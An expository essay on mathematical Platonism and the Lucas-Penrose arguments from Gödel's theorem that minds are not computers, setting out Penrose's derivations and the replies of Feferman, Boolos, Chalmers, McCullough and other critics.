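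Benacerraf assumed that knowing about something requires a causal connection with it. Many philosophers came to doubt this, partly because people know things about the future. In the 1980s Hartry Field restated the problem without the assumption. If Platonism is right, mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are very often true, and this match between beliefs and facts calls for an explanation. Field compared it to a person who was always right about what was happening in a remote village in Nepal. One would expect an explanation, such as telephone calls, and would be suspicious of anyone who said there could not be one.

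Logic explains some of the match, because anyone who starts from true axioms and reasons correctly will reach true theorems. It is harder to explain how people come to have true axioms. Gödel suggested that intuitions support axioms in the way that observations support laws of nature. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue in *Intuition and Observation* that the comparison fails because mathematicians agree less about intuitions than scientists do about observations. For example, the axiom of choice, which Penrose is inclined to doubt, sounds obvious to many people, but it implies that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size, which sounds absurd. Ash and Clarke-Doane also distinguish how mathematical beliefs are justified from how they come to be reliably true. Even if intuitions justified the axioms, Field's question would remain.

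Platonists can reply that the mind somehow makes contact with objects outside space and time, that some mathematical objects are in space and time after all, or that knowing about something does not require contact with it.

In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose suggested that the mind makes contact with Plato's world when it perceives a mathematical idea. Mathematicians often have quite different mental pictures of the same theorem, and he thought they can still understand one another because each is in touch with the same truths. He added that no information, in the technical sense, passes between the worlds. A message carries information by ruling out possibilities, and a mathematical truth rules out none because it could not have been otherwise.

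This last idea does not remove the problem. A student who sees that there are infinitely many primes ends up in a different state from one who mistakenly thinks they run out. Contact with the Platonic world is supposed to explain that difference, so that world must affect the student's mind, whether or not the effect is called information. Penrose's circle of worlds does not explain the difference either, because if mathematics governs the physics of the brain, it governs the mistaken student's brain just as strictly. Penrose later listed the grasp of mathematics among his mysteries, which is more candid than explaining it by contact.

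Other Platonists try to explain mathematical knowledge without contact with the Platonic world. W. V. Quine argued that people are justified in believing in numbers because their best scientific theories refer to them, much as they are justified in believing in electrons. The accuracy of physics would then support mathematics as well. But Quine's argument gives little support to the large part of mathematics that scientists never use, which Penrose thinks is equally real. Mark Balaguer, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics*, has developed a bolder answer, in which every consistent theory describes some part of the mathematical world. To know about that world, people would need only to avoid contradictions. This solves most of the problem, but it has a consequence Penrose would not accept. The axiom of choice would be true of some objects and false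 of others, and neither group would be the real sets any more than the other.

*Platonism, De Re, and (Philosophy of) Mathematical Practice* (2023) defends a more modest Platonism, which simply takes mathematical statements literally, as statements about objects. It treats the existence of mathematics as obvious from its history and practice, and discusses only how best to account for it. This view comes close to the objectivity that Penrose sometimes says is all he means by the Platonic world, but it leaves out the idea that mathematics came before the physical world and governs it.

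### The same observations without a Platonic world

Popper thought that people made the numbers and then discovered facts about them. ThatsMaths' *Invention or Discovery?* (2014) similarly proposes that people invent definitions and discover theorems. This accounts for the Mandelbrot set just as well as Penrose's view does. Mathematicians made up the rule, and the tendrils and the digits of π followed from it regardless of what they wanted. Scientific American's *Is the Mathematical World Real?* observes that doing mathematics encourages people to treat it as both invented and discovered, as one would expect if it were both.

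A formalist can say much the same. We choose the rules but not what they allow, so a proof that was correct in ancient Greece is still correct. Penrose thinks that Gödel refuted formalism, but formalism has a simpler problem. The claim that certain axioms never lead to a contradiction covers infinitely many possible derivations, most of which nobody will ever write down. Gödel's code numbers turn this into a claim about whole numbers. So the formalist, who hoped to replace facts about numbers with facts about symbols, still needs facts that go beyond anything people have done, as does Popper. This is a strong argument that some mathematical truths are objective, but it does not show that numbers are objects outside space and time.

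Field defended fictionalism. He held that "2 + 2 = 4" is true only in the sense that "Oliver Twist lived in London" is true. On his view, it is correct according to a story, but it is not literally true because there are no numbers. Fictionalists have no trouble with the problem of access, since people can know a story they wrote. They can also explain why mathematicians agree, because the story has strict rules for what may come next.

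Fictionalists find it harder to explain why mathematics is useful in physics, because stories do not usually help predict physical events. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Field tried to solve this problem by restating Newton's theory of gravity using relations between points of space and time instead of numbers. He argued that mathematics only shortens deductions that could in principle be made without it. Extending this approach to quantum theory, which uses complex numbers, has proved much harder, so these numbers may be better evidence against fictionalism than the Mandelbrot set is. Popper's view explains the usefulness of mathematics more easily, because mathematicians may have developed their first concepts in response to the physical world, and physicists can choose from a large stock of later ones. Neither point fully explains why complex numbers fit quantum theory so well.

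The accounts do lead to different expectations about questions that the accepted axioms leave open. The best known is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Cohen showed that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. Someone who believes in a single world of sets should expect the hypothesis to have a definite answer. A fictionalist can say that it has none, just as there is no fact about how many hairs Oliver Twist had on his head. Of the 478 philosophers who answered PhilPapers' question about the hypothesis, 38 per cent thought that it has a definite answer and 29 per cent thought that it does not.

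If mathematicians found a new axiom that settled the continuum hypothesis, and nearly all of them came to find it compelling for independent reasons, that would be some evidence for Penrose's view. Gödel hoped for such an axiom. Set theorists have proposed several but disagree on which to accept. Even if they agreed, a fictionalist could explain the agreement as a shared preference for one story.

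## The first argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem needs only statements that a particular computation, such as the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, would run for ever. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) points out that even the weakest Platonist regards such statements as definitely true or false. The argument therefore does not depend on whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer, and people who disagree about infinite sets can still discuss it.

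If some algorithm could establish everything that mathematicians can, how minds grasp mathematics would be much less mysterious. Brains would carry out the algorithm, and evolution and schooling would explain how they came to have it. So Penrose has to show that no algorithm could do this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, a successful argument would refute both the theory that the mind is a computer and the view that people could in principle build a machine with all human cognitive abilities. It would not prove that numbers exist outside space and time, because a nominalist can also believe that some computations never stop and that people can find out which.

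### Lucas and the mechanist

The argument is older than Penrose's books. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, finds an early form of it in a 1941 paper by the logician Emil Post, who wrote that once somebody has made a logic machine, people can prove a theorem that it does not prove. Post then decided that this shows only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can, not that people aren't machines.

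The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas drew the bolder conclusion in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). He argued that a machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, which can be written down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. Whatever the machine can produce as true will be a theorem of that system. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.

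Lucas treats this as a game. The mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, specifies a machine, and Lucas finds the sentence it cannot produce. The mechanist may add this sentence to the machine, but that creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine programmed to keep adding its own Gödel sentences would have one that it could not produce. Turing had remarked in 1950 that people can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replies that this is enough, because the mechanist needs a single machine that can do everything a mind can.

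A system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so Lucas has to know that the mechanist's machine is consistent. He later suggested asking the mechanist whether the machine would produce its own Gödel sentence. If so, the machine is inconsistent and a poor model of the mind. If not, it is consistent, and Lucas can assert the sentence himself. Krajewski answers that the mechanist may not know, and that a machine could follow the same procedure and reach the same conclusions.

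Krajewski also proves that any such method supplies sentences that contradict one another. Suppose that Lucas has a fixed, step-by-step method that supplies, for every consistent machine, a sentence of arithmetic that the machine does not produce. Since the method is an algorithm, one could build a machine L that produces every sentence the method supplies. If L were consistent, the method would have to supply a sentence that L does not produce, which is impossible. So L is inconsistent, and therefore Lucas's sentences contradict one another. This happens because no algorithm can supply a sentence for every consistent machine without also supplying one for some inconsistent machines.

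Lucas maintained that he was relying on a style of reasoning that nobody could specify completely. Krajewski replies that Gödel's construction is a definite procedure, and that if Lucas assumes people can pick out consistent machines in a way no algorithm could match, he assumes what he set out to prove. This is a good objection to the proof, though it leaves open whether people have such a power. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply in the journal that had published Lucas's paper, similarly declined to defend mechanism but doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the question.

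### One algorithm for all mathematicians

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952–53, from a course by the logician Steen. He recalls that he had been close to believing that minds are computers, and had worried that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason. He was "enormously gratified" to learn that the theorem instead showed how to go beyond any system of rules, if one trusts the rules.

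By 1989 Penrose thought that Lucas's reasoning needed a further step. In his 1990 summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, he concedes that a mathematician who followed an algorithm might have no way to know what it was. He therefore considers mathematicians as a community. An argument that convinces one mathematician will convince the others once they understand it, unless it contains an error. So if mathematicians follow algorithms, these must all be equivalent to one shared algorithm. The mathematicians could never know that they used this algorithm, because they would then construct its Gödel sentence and accept that too. The algorithm would have to be so complicated or obscure that nobody could know it was valid. Penrose thinks this is absurd, because mathematicians break proofs down into steps that anyone can see are correct, rather than submitting to obscure rules.

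The journal printed the summary with commentaries, several of which attacked this step. In *An undefended flank*, Butterfield objects that the algorithm could be too complex for anyone to survey even though the proofs meet the strictest standards. Penrose's argument confuses the steps of a proof with the process that leads somebody to accept them. For example, it is easy to check a pocket calculator's answer to 2 + 2, but few people who do so could explain the circuits that produced it.

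Two other commentators questioned the shared algorithm. The logician Martin Davis found nothing puzzling in the agreement among mathematicians, since anyone can check a formal proof mechanically once the axioms are settled. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that mathematicians do disagree about axioms, such as the axiom of choice, so any algorithm they shared would not be fully precise, and nobody can construct a Gödel sentence for an imprecise algorithm. Penrose's restriction to computations that never stop partly answers Chalmers's objection, because mathematicians disagree much less about these, but it does not answer Butterfield's.

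### The derivation of 1994

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gives the argument in terms of Turing's work on computations that never stop. In his retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explains why he had chosen Gödel's theorem instead. Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but he thought Gödel's offered more because it raises the question of truth.

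Penrose's derivation starts with a numbered list of all the computations that take a whole number as input. C_q(n) is the qth computation on the list, applied to the number n. Suppose that the methods by which mathematicians establish that computations never stop amount to a procedure A. Given q and n, A may stop, and this is the signal that C_q(n) never stops. Penrose assumes that A is sound, so that if A(q, n) stops, C_q(n) really does run for ever. He does not assume that A settles every case. If A(q, n) never stops, it has given no answer. The derivation then goes as follows:

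1. Let q be the same number as n. Then if A(n, n) stops, C_n(n) never stops.
2. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it is itself one of the computations on the list. Call it the kth, so that A(n, n) = C_k(n).
3. Let n be k. Then A(k, k) = C_k(k).
4. By step 1, if A(k, k) stops, C_k(k) never stops. But these are the same computation, so if C_k(k) stops, it never stops.
5. Hence C_k(k) never stops. Neither does A(k, k), so A never signals this fact.

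One sound procedure A imitates C_q(n) step by step, recording the machine's internal state, head position and tape contents at each stage. If a stage repeats, the computation must loop for ever, and A stops. If the computation stops, A enters an endless loop. A therefore never stops wrongly, but it misses computations that run for ever without repeating a stage, such as one that counts upwards. In C_k(k), A imitates its own imitation of itself. The record keeps growing, so no stage repeats, and the computation runs for ever without A detecting that it will.

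### Seeing that the computation never stops

In his review *Penrose is Wrong*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995) calls this derivation convincing. But steps 1 and 4 depend on A being sound. If A might be mistaken, A(k, k) could stop and falsely signal that C_k(k) never stops, which would be an error but not a contradiction. Without the assumption that A is sound, Penrose has shown only that *if* A is sound, C_k(k) never stops, and an algorithm can derive this conditional as easily as a person can.

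The derivation uses the assumption that A is sound for only one case, C_k(k). Being right about this case means that if A(k, k) stops, C_k(k) does not. But A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation, so this is equivalent to the conclusion that it never stops. People can therefore "see" the conclusion only if they have some other reason to trust A. They have one for the procedure that looks for repetitions, because it is easy to understand why its signals are always right.

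Such a reason is much harder to find for a procedure with anything like the powers of real mathematicians. Suppose A searches through everything that follows from the standard axioms of set theory, in which one can express almost all of mathematics, and stops if it finds a proof that C_q(n) runs for ever. If the axioms are consistent, A is sound, because one can prove that a computation stops by writing out its steps, and a proof that it runs for ever would contradict this. But if the axioms are inconsistent, anything follows from them, including the statement that C_k(k) runs for ever. A would find that proof and stop, and so C_k(k) would stop. Seeing that C_k(k) never stops therefore amounts to seeing that the axioms are consistent.

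In a commentary on Penrose's 1990 summary, the logician George Boolos denied that anyone can see this. He told a true story about a distinguished set theorist, J, who sent another, M, a supposed proof that a somewhat stronger set of axioms was inconsistent. M found an error on about page 39, and may have been fairly confident of finding one, but did not know beforehand that there would be one. Boolos asked how mathematicians can be sure that they are better off than Frege was in May 1902, a month before Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction in his system. He suggested that a million-page derivation of 0 = 1 might turn up in two hundred years. Boolos granted that people can see that the standard axioms of arithmetic contain no falsehoods, but these cover only part of mathematics.

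This objection seems right to me. Many mathematicians are extremely confident that set theory is consistent, and they have good reasons, including more than a century of use. But a machine could act on the same confidence. Chalmers said in 1990 that people accept Gödel sentences because of a "built-in faith" in their mathematical systems, which a programmer could also build into a machine. If the machine added the consistency of set theory to its axioms, it would have a new Gödel sentence, which people could accept only by extending their faith too.

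In his review *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Feferman (1995) adds that understanding what a system's axioms are about is not the only way to gain confidence in it. Logicians can sometimes show that a system F is consistent if another system F′ is, where they have better reasons to trust F′. According to Feferman, this method can justify all the mathematics that scientists apply, starting from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and without requiring a Platonic world of sets.

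Feferman also found technical mistakes in Penrose's logic. Penrose used "sound" in different senses and treated two kinds of consistency as nearly interchangeable. He also said that a consistent system remains consistent when one adds the statement that it is consistent. Feferman's counterexample is a system F that consists of the ordinary axioms of arithmetic plus the false axiom that they are inconsistent. F is consistent by Gödel's second theorem. But adding the true statement that F is consistent produces a contradiction, because it implies that the ordinary axioms, which are part of F, are consistent, and the false axiom denies this.

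Penrose accepted these corrections and changed later printings of the book. He said that the errors came from his dealings with the literature and not from his own reasoning, which needs soundness only for computations that never stop. Feferman agreed that the errors alone did not undermine the argument. The argument's main difficulty is its assumption that people can know A to be sound.

Penrose's official conclusion, that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true, allows for this. In 1996 he remarked that none of his nine critics had disputed it. McDermott thinks the conclusion is true but harmless, because nobody should have supposed that people are sound algorithms, let alone knowably sound ones. A mechanist can still hold that people follow an unsound algorithm, one that they could discover but not know to be sound, or one that is too complicated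 to know. Penrose acknowledged that these were logical possibilities, but asked, "But are they really plausible explanations?"

### An algorithm that makes mistakes

People make mistakes in mathematics, so an algorithm that matched them exactly would make mistakes as well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are more like a machine's occasional malfunctions than its normal operation. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could output any statement. People, however, withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction.

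McDermott shows that machines need not behave as Lucas feared. He imagines a program that replies to any statement P by printing "P and not-P", except that it correctly answers "False" to "The earth is flat" and "True" to "The earth is not flat". It contradicts itself on almost every subject but is always right about whether the earth is flat. The rules governing the computer's internal states are consistent even though its statements about the world are not, and its inconsistent statements do not commit it to asserting everything. Likewise, a program could be right about nearly all of mathematics despite an inconsistency that hardly ever mattered.

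Penrose has a different reason for thinking that unsoundness does not help the mechanist. Suppose mathematicians came to believe that a particular system F underlay their understanding. He says it would be unreasonable of them not to believe in the basis of their own convictions, so they would also believe that F was sound. They would then accept its Gödel sentence, which F cannot derive, and so could no longer believe that F was the basis of everything they accept. His argument does not depend on whether F is actually sound.

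McDermott rejects the step from believing that one is F to believing that F is sound. He says that if somebody handed him the text of a program and claimed that it embodied him, he would have every reason to think that some of its conclusions were wrong. Similarly, an author may believe every sentence in a book but apologise in the preface for the errors that must remain. A person can have good grounds for each of many beliefs and also for thinking that they are not all true.

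Penrose replies that mathematicians' errors are correctable. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and its mistake was found in 1890. McDermott concludes that the mathematical community was committed to a contradiction for those eleven years, and he sees no reason to think any other period is different. Penrose emphasises that somebody did find the mistake, and that Kempe's idea contributed to the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would come "crashing to the ground". The critics' argument doesn't require anything so drastic, because one undiscovered error in a remote part of set theory would make the whole body of accepted mathematics unsound in the logician's sense without affecting the design of a bridge. But Penrose is right that a mechanist should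 say something about how errors are corrected, because people do seem to converge on the right answers.

Putnam offered such an account in his 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, which Krajewski quotes. Mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved, so a program that simulates them would need to be able to withdraw statements it has accepted. Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs, because it concerns systems in which a theorem, once derived, remains a theorem. It may not apply to the statements that the program never withdraws either, because there may be no algorithm for listing them, since the program may still withdraw a statement it has kept so far.

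Penrose had tried to close this gap with a story about robot mathematicians that put a star on the statements they regard as unassailable. They occasionally star something false, but he supposes that chance plays a part in this, so one could catch the errors by comparing many copies of the robots in slightly different circumstances and allowing a fixed time for corrections. He considers only statements of up to c symbols, of which there are finitely many. Together these precautions define a procedure that should make no errors.

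The argument then relies on large numbers taking very few symbols to write. One million has only seven digits, so the description of the filtering procedure for statements of up to a million symbols is hardly longer than the description for a thousand. For a large enough length limit c, the statement that this procedure's own C_k(k) never stops will have fewer than c symbols, so the procedure is supposed to cover it. If the filter works, the statement is true, but the procedure does not include it. Penrose thinks that the robots, who know how people built them, could work this out and would give the statement a star. To avoid the contradiction, the mechanist would have to say that errors are somehow arranged to get through every computable filter.

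McDermott calls the reasoning "quite ingenious" and accepts that any reliable procedure of this type must be incomplete. But he denies that the robots, or people, could see that the missing statement is true, because they would need to know that the filter never fails. The program for a community of mathematicians might have to include a simulation of a large part of their surroundings, and he cannot imagine how anyone would prove that it never made a mistake. Penrose protests that this does not answer the point about a conspiracy, but the mechanist does not need a conspiracy. Even if the filter removed every error, a careful robot would hesitate to say so, and would therefore not star the statement. The robots would then be following a sound procedure without knowing that it was sound.

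### Idealised mathematicians

Penrose usually answers the objection from errors by saying that his argument concerns what people could establish in principle, given enough time and care, rather than what actual mathematicians do. He allows that real mathematicians fall short of this ideal, and that it may seem possible for them to be computers even though the ideal is not computable. But he asks how computers could strive for a non-computable ideal and manage to approach it.

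An algorithm can approach a non-computable ideal, however. Consider a program that labels every computation on Penrose's list "never stops", then runs them all, a few steps at a time, and changes the label of each one that stops. Every label is eventually right, and none changes more than once. Yet no algorithm could compute all the final labels, since that would solve the halting problem. The program cannot always determine whether a current label is final, and it is doubtful whether mathematicians always can either.

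Feferman is also uneasy about the idealisation, for a different reason. He observes that mathematicians do not find proofs by generating one formal proof after another until they reach the statement they want to prove. They use insight, inspiration and rough reasoning, for which there are no general rules, and can check a proof mechanically only after they have found it. Feferman takes this to show that mathematical thought, as it actually happens, is not mechanical. But his observation counts only against the idea that mathematicians work like a very crude program, since a machine could also use rough guesses to decide where to look. Whether computers can find important theorems is a separate question, and their record so far can help answer it.

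Like Penrose, Feferman was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction. Penrose suspected that many people reject the argument out of an "almost religious" attachment to the idea that minds are computers, but this can't explain why Feferman rejected it.

The idealisation also affects what the argument can show about the physical world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce exactly the same output, and nobody could observe that the person was doing something non-computable. Penrose answered that astronomers can infer a theory of gravity even though they have only a finite number of observations of the planets. He added that a program with stored answers to every possible series of questions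 would need vastly more memory than the person it imitated, and that whoever supplied the answers would have to know which were correct.

Penrose's reply is partly persuasive. People can reasonably infer a general capacity from limited evidence, as they do when they credit a child with understanding addition. But if the non-computability of mathematicians is inferred this way, it has to be weighed against other explanations of the same behaviour. One is that people are fallible algorithms with a great deal of training, and finite evidence cannot logically rule this out.

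### An algorithm that people could find but not trust

Penrose gave more attention to the possibility that people follow a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Gödel had thought that somebody might even discover a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition, though nobody could prove that it was equivalent, or that it produced only correct theorems. Penrose calls the machine's algorithm T. For his purposes, T would list exactly those computations that people could, in principle, prove never stop.

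Penrose considers T very far-fetched, though he does not claim it is impossible. T would have to deal correctly with questions that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle, because people can apply Gödel's procedure to those axioms. Such questions did not affect whether early humans survived, so natural selection could not have built the answers in. He finds it more believable that selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which happened to be useful for set theory as well as for hunting.

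The evolutionary argument has some force against the idea of a special algorithm for set theory, but a general capacity to reason could also be computational. Franklin Boyle, another commentator on Penrose's summary, complained that Penrose had ignored learning and had treated any algorithm in the mind as fixed from birth. People who learned to reason about tools, animals and one another might later apply the same methods to numbers. It is also unclear whether people reach so far beyond the axioms of set theory. They can do so by trusting that the axioms are consistent, but as Boolos argued, people do not see that the axioms are consistent.

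Penrose also finds it implausible that mathematicians could understand T without being able to tell that it was sound. If T was an ordinary formal system, they could examine its axioms and rules one at a time. This is reasonable if T is a short list of axioms that look like mathematics, but T might be a large program with no separate axioms to examine. Penrose sees no good reason to expect that building such programs would lead to T, unless one already believes that minds are computational. Yet the mechanist needs only the possibility that T exists, which Penrose does not deny. His case against T is a judgement about what is likely, and Gödel's theorem does not settle that.

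### An algorithm too complicated to know

The mechanist can also say that the algorithm is so complicated that nobody will ever write it down. According to Krajewski, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Lucas's argument cannot exclude this, and that people could be machines without being able to know which machines they are. The C_k(k) derivation leads to the same result, because one needs to know what A is, as well as that it is sound, to work out k and understand what the computation does.

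Penrose complains that his critics make this look too easy by asking whether a particular person, often Penrose himself, could know his or her own "personal algorithm". He was writing about the principles that mathematicians share, which ought to be knowable because mathematicians teach them to one another. Butterfield's objection applies here too. Mathematicians teach one another methods of proof, and it does not follow that these methods are the program that runs in their brains.

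To answer people who believe in a hidden program, Penrose asks how the program came about rather than what it is. Perhaps nobody could understand the finished robot mathematician, but its makers would know the procedures that led to it, such as artificial neural networks, random inputs and simulated evolution. Penrose accepts that these could produce something of almost unimaginable complexity. But the procedures are themselves computational, so one could in principle use them to construct a formal system that yields every assertion the robots will ever star as unassailable. The robots could learn how their makers had built them, and so know the system. If they also trusted it, they would accept its Gödel sentence, which it cannot yield.

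This answers the claim that nobody could write the algorithm down, because a description of the procedures that produce the robots also indirectly describes whatever the robots will say. But it does not show that anybody could know the algorithm to be sound. Someone who knew everything about a mathematician's genes, upbringing and education would still not know that she would never make a mistake. Similarly, robots could have a complete account of their own construction and still not know in advance whether their conclusions would be reliable.

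Krajewski sorts the criticisms of Lucas into two kinds that contradict each other. One assumes that people are consistent machines who do not know it, and the other that they may be inconsistent machines. He thinks this contradiction has made the refutation look less decisive than it is, because people must be either consistent or not, and Lucas's argument fails in both cases. Quinon (2020), in *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, reports Krajewski's diagnosis that the argument needs an extra assumption, that the human mind is consistent, which nobody can formalise. Penrose might accept that he makes such an assumption and call it sensible. The mechanist can agree, because believing that human mathematics is sound is different from knowing it in the way the derivation requires, and a machine could have the same belief about its own mathematics without being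 able to prove it.

Penrose still regards the simple argument as his real reason for thinking that the mind is not a computer. In 1996, however, he said that most of his critics had overlooked a separate argument in the same book, in which a mathematician starts by supposing "I am F".

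## Penrose's second argument and its formal analysis

The "I am F" argument comes near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, where Penrose sums it up in an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician. Chalmers was the only one of the nine commentators Penrose answered in 1996 who discussed it in detail. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers found it much more interesting than the C_k(k) argument and thought most readers had missed it because Penrose had buried it so deeply.

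The C_k(k) argument works only if people can know that a procedure with all the powers of mathematicians is sound. In the newer argument, a mathematician trusts the ordinary methods of proof, supposes that some formal system F captures them all, and infers that F must be sound, without having to inspect F.

### Supposing that I am F

Penrose uses "I am F" as shorthand for the claim that F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use. He also considers a larger system, F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. The mathematician then reasons:

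1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. "I am F" is true, by supposition, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So F′ is sound.
4. F′ is therefore consistent. Its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F can establish whatever I can, including this conditional.
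6. F′ contains F and the axiom "I am F", so F′ can prove G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F.

Since F could have been any such system, Penrose concludes that no formal system captures human mathematics.

Penrose uses F′ to answer an objection to simpler versions of the argument. If brain scientists discovered that a mathematician was the system F and told her, she could accept F's Gödel sentence without contradiction, because she would be relying on information from outside F. The larger system F′ already includes that information, so learning it would not take her beyond F′.

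Chalmers states the argument using the supposition "I *know* that I am F", so he takes it to show only that nobody could know which system they were. He thought that even this would trouble supporters of artificial intelligence, because it would mean that scientists could never discover the program behind human reasoning. Penrose replied that he needs to suppose only "I am F", which gives the stronger conclusion that people are not identical to any system they could come across, whether or not they believe it. Later work by logicians showed that this difference matters a great deal.

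### Trusting one's own reasoning

Chalmers found no obvious flaw at first, although the argument seemed to reach its conclusion "as if by magic". He came to think that the problem was in step 2, where the mathematician is certain that her own methods are sound. With the help of Daryl McCullough, another of the nine commentators, he adapted a result of the logician Martin Löb to show that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction.

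Let B(X) mean that a mathematician unassailably believes X. Gödel's method for constructing sentences about provability works for belief too, and it yields a sentence G for which she can prove:

G ↔ not B(G).

Chalmers assumes that she can do arithmetic, draws the consequences of what she believes, and can tell what she believes. He also assumes that she is certain she does not believe any contradiction. Then:

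- If she believed G, she would notice this, and so believe B(G). She would also believe "not B(G)", which follows from G. She would then believe a contradiction.
- She is certain that she believes no contradictions, so she concludes that she does not believe G.
- But that is what G amounts to. She has therefore proved G, and so she believes it.

She is now committed both to believing G and to not believing it. The reasoning does not involve F, a program or a machine, so a mathematician with a non-computable mind would have the same problem. Chalmers concludes that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption, and that people may be sound but cannot be unassailably certain that they are.

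In his review *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, McCullough (1995) puts the point in ordinary words with the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." If it is one of Penrose's unassailable beliefs, it is false. So if all his unassailable beliefs are true, it is not among them, and the sentence is true. Penrose can follow this reasoning, so if he is certain that he is sound, he will accept the sentence and thereby make it false.

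Other people can accept the sentence safely, but this does not make them better reasoners than Penrose. McCullough imagines a woman whose brain is wired to two lights. One flashes if she believes the answer to a question is yes, and the other if she believes it is no. The experimenter asks her, "Will the 'no' light flash?" Whichever answer she believes will be wrong, however carefully she thinks, while a bystander watching the lights can answer correctly.

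McCullough also shows that the limit does not depend on computation. If every truth of arithmetic is added to the usual axioms of set theory, no algorithm can list the resulting system's theorems. Set theory can still define them, however, so the system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Similarly, if scientists had a mathematical description of an idealised human brain, even a non-computable one, they could define the statements that such a brain would find unassailable and construct a Gödel sentence for it. McCullough infers that Penrose's reasoning, if it worked, would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind. That would support position D, the view that science cannot explain the mind, which Penrose rejects.

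Penrose had noticed part of this, pointing out in 1996 that his book applies the same kind of reasoning to machines that can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no algorithm can settle. If the "I am F" argument is sound and also covers such machines, a brain could not produce mathematical understanding merely by having access to something like the lamp that reveals which programs stop, so Penrose would need physics that goes beyond that too. He said it would be interesting to know how far the argument could be taken.

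McCullough gives an example of how someone who reasons carefully could be unable to vouch for the result. A mathematician starts with the axioms of arithmetic, trusts them, and adds the statement that they are consistent. He trusts the enlarged system and does the same again. After infinitely many rounds, he combines everything into a single "Omega theory", adds the statement that this is consistent, and carries on. Each step looks safe. But if he wrote down the entire procedure, including his decision to trust each new system, the resulting system would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent, so he always has to leave some of his trust out of the rules.

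### Penrose's restriction

Penrose thought it far too drastic to conclude that mathematicians cannot trust their own proofs. He blamed the contradiction on allowing beliefs about anything at all, just as set theorists run into contradictions when they talk about the set of all sets. His remedy was to consider only statements that a particular computation never stops, which he calls P-sentences.

He gives the example of a believer that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. No algorithm could do this, so the believer is not a computer. It can reflect privately that all its assertions are true, and no contradiction follows. The troublesome sentence G would be the claim that G is not among its assertions, but for this believer G is not a P-sentence, so it never has to assert G.

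This is a good answer to the suggestion that self-trust is always inconsistent. It also seems to favour Penrose, because for a machine, the claim that it will never assert G is a P-sentence. But the argument works against a machine only if the machine knows which machine it is, since otherwise it cannot connect its own assertions with the program's output.

The restriction also weakens the argument. In step 5, F must yield the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)". G(F′) is a P-sentence, but the whole conditional is not, because "I am F" is a claim about what people can prove. If F has to match people only on P-sentences, it need not yield the conditional, and step 6 fails. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, makes the same objection to restricting the argument to arithmetical statements, a wider class. He also considers excluding only the paradoxical sentences. Nobody has found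 a satisfactory way to separate these from the rest, and Penrose would need one that a machine could apply, because otherwise F could not reproduce his reasoning.

### Two principles that cannot both hold

Logicians soon agreed that the argument was inconclusive but found it harder to say exactly why. Per Lindström wrote two papers on it, in 2001 and 2006. In *Mechanism, Truth, and Penrose's New Argument* (2003), Shapiro argued that Penrose's premises are inconsistent because they rely on unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which apply even to sentences about truth and knowability. He challenged opponents of mechanism to produce a sound argument without such notions.

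Stern confirms this by reconstructing the argument line by line. Let K(X) mean that people can in principle prove X. The argument needs two principles:

- Whatever people can prove is true, so K(X) implies X.
- If the argument establishes X, then people can prove X, so K(X) holds.

John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that the two contradict each other, though both look undeniable. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "not K(G)". If K(G) held, G would be true, and so K(G) would not hold. Hence K(G) does not hold, which means that G is true. But this proves G, so K(G) holds, which is a contradiction.

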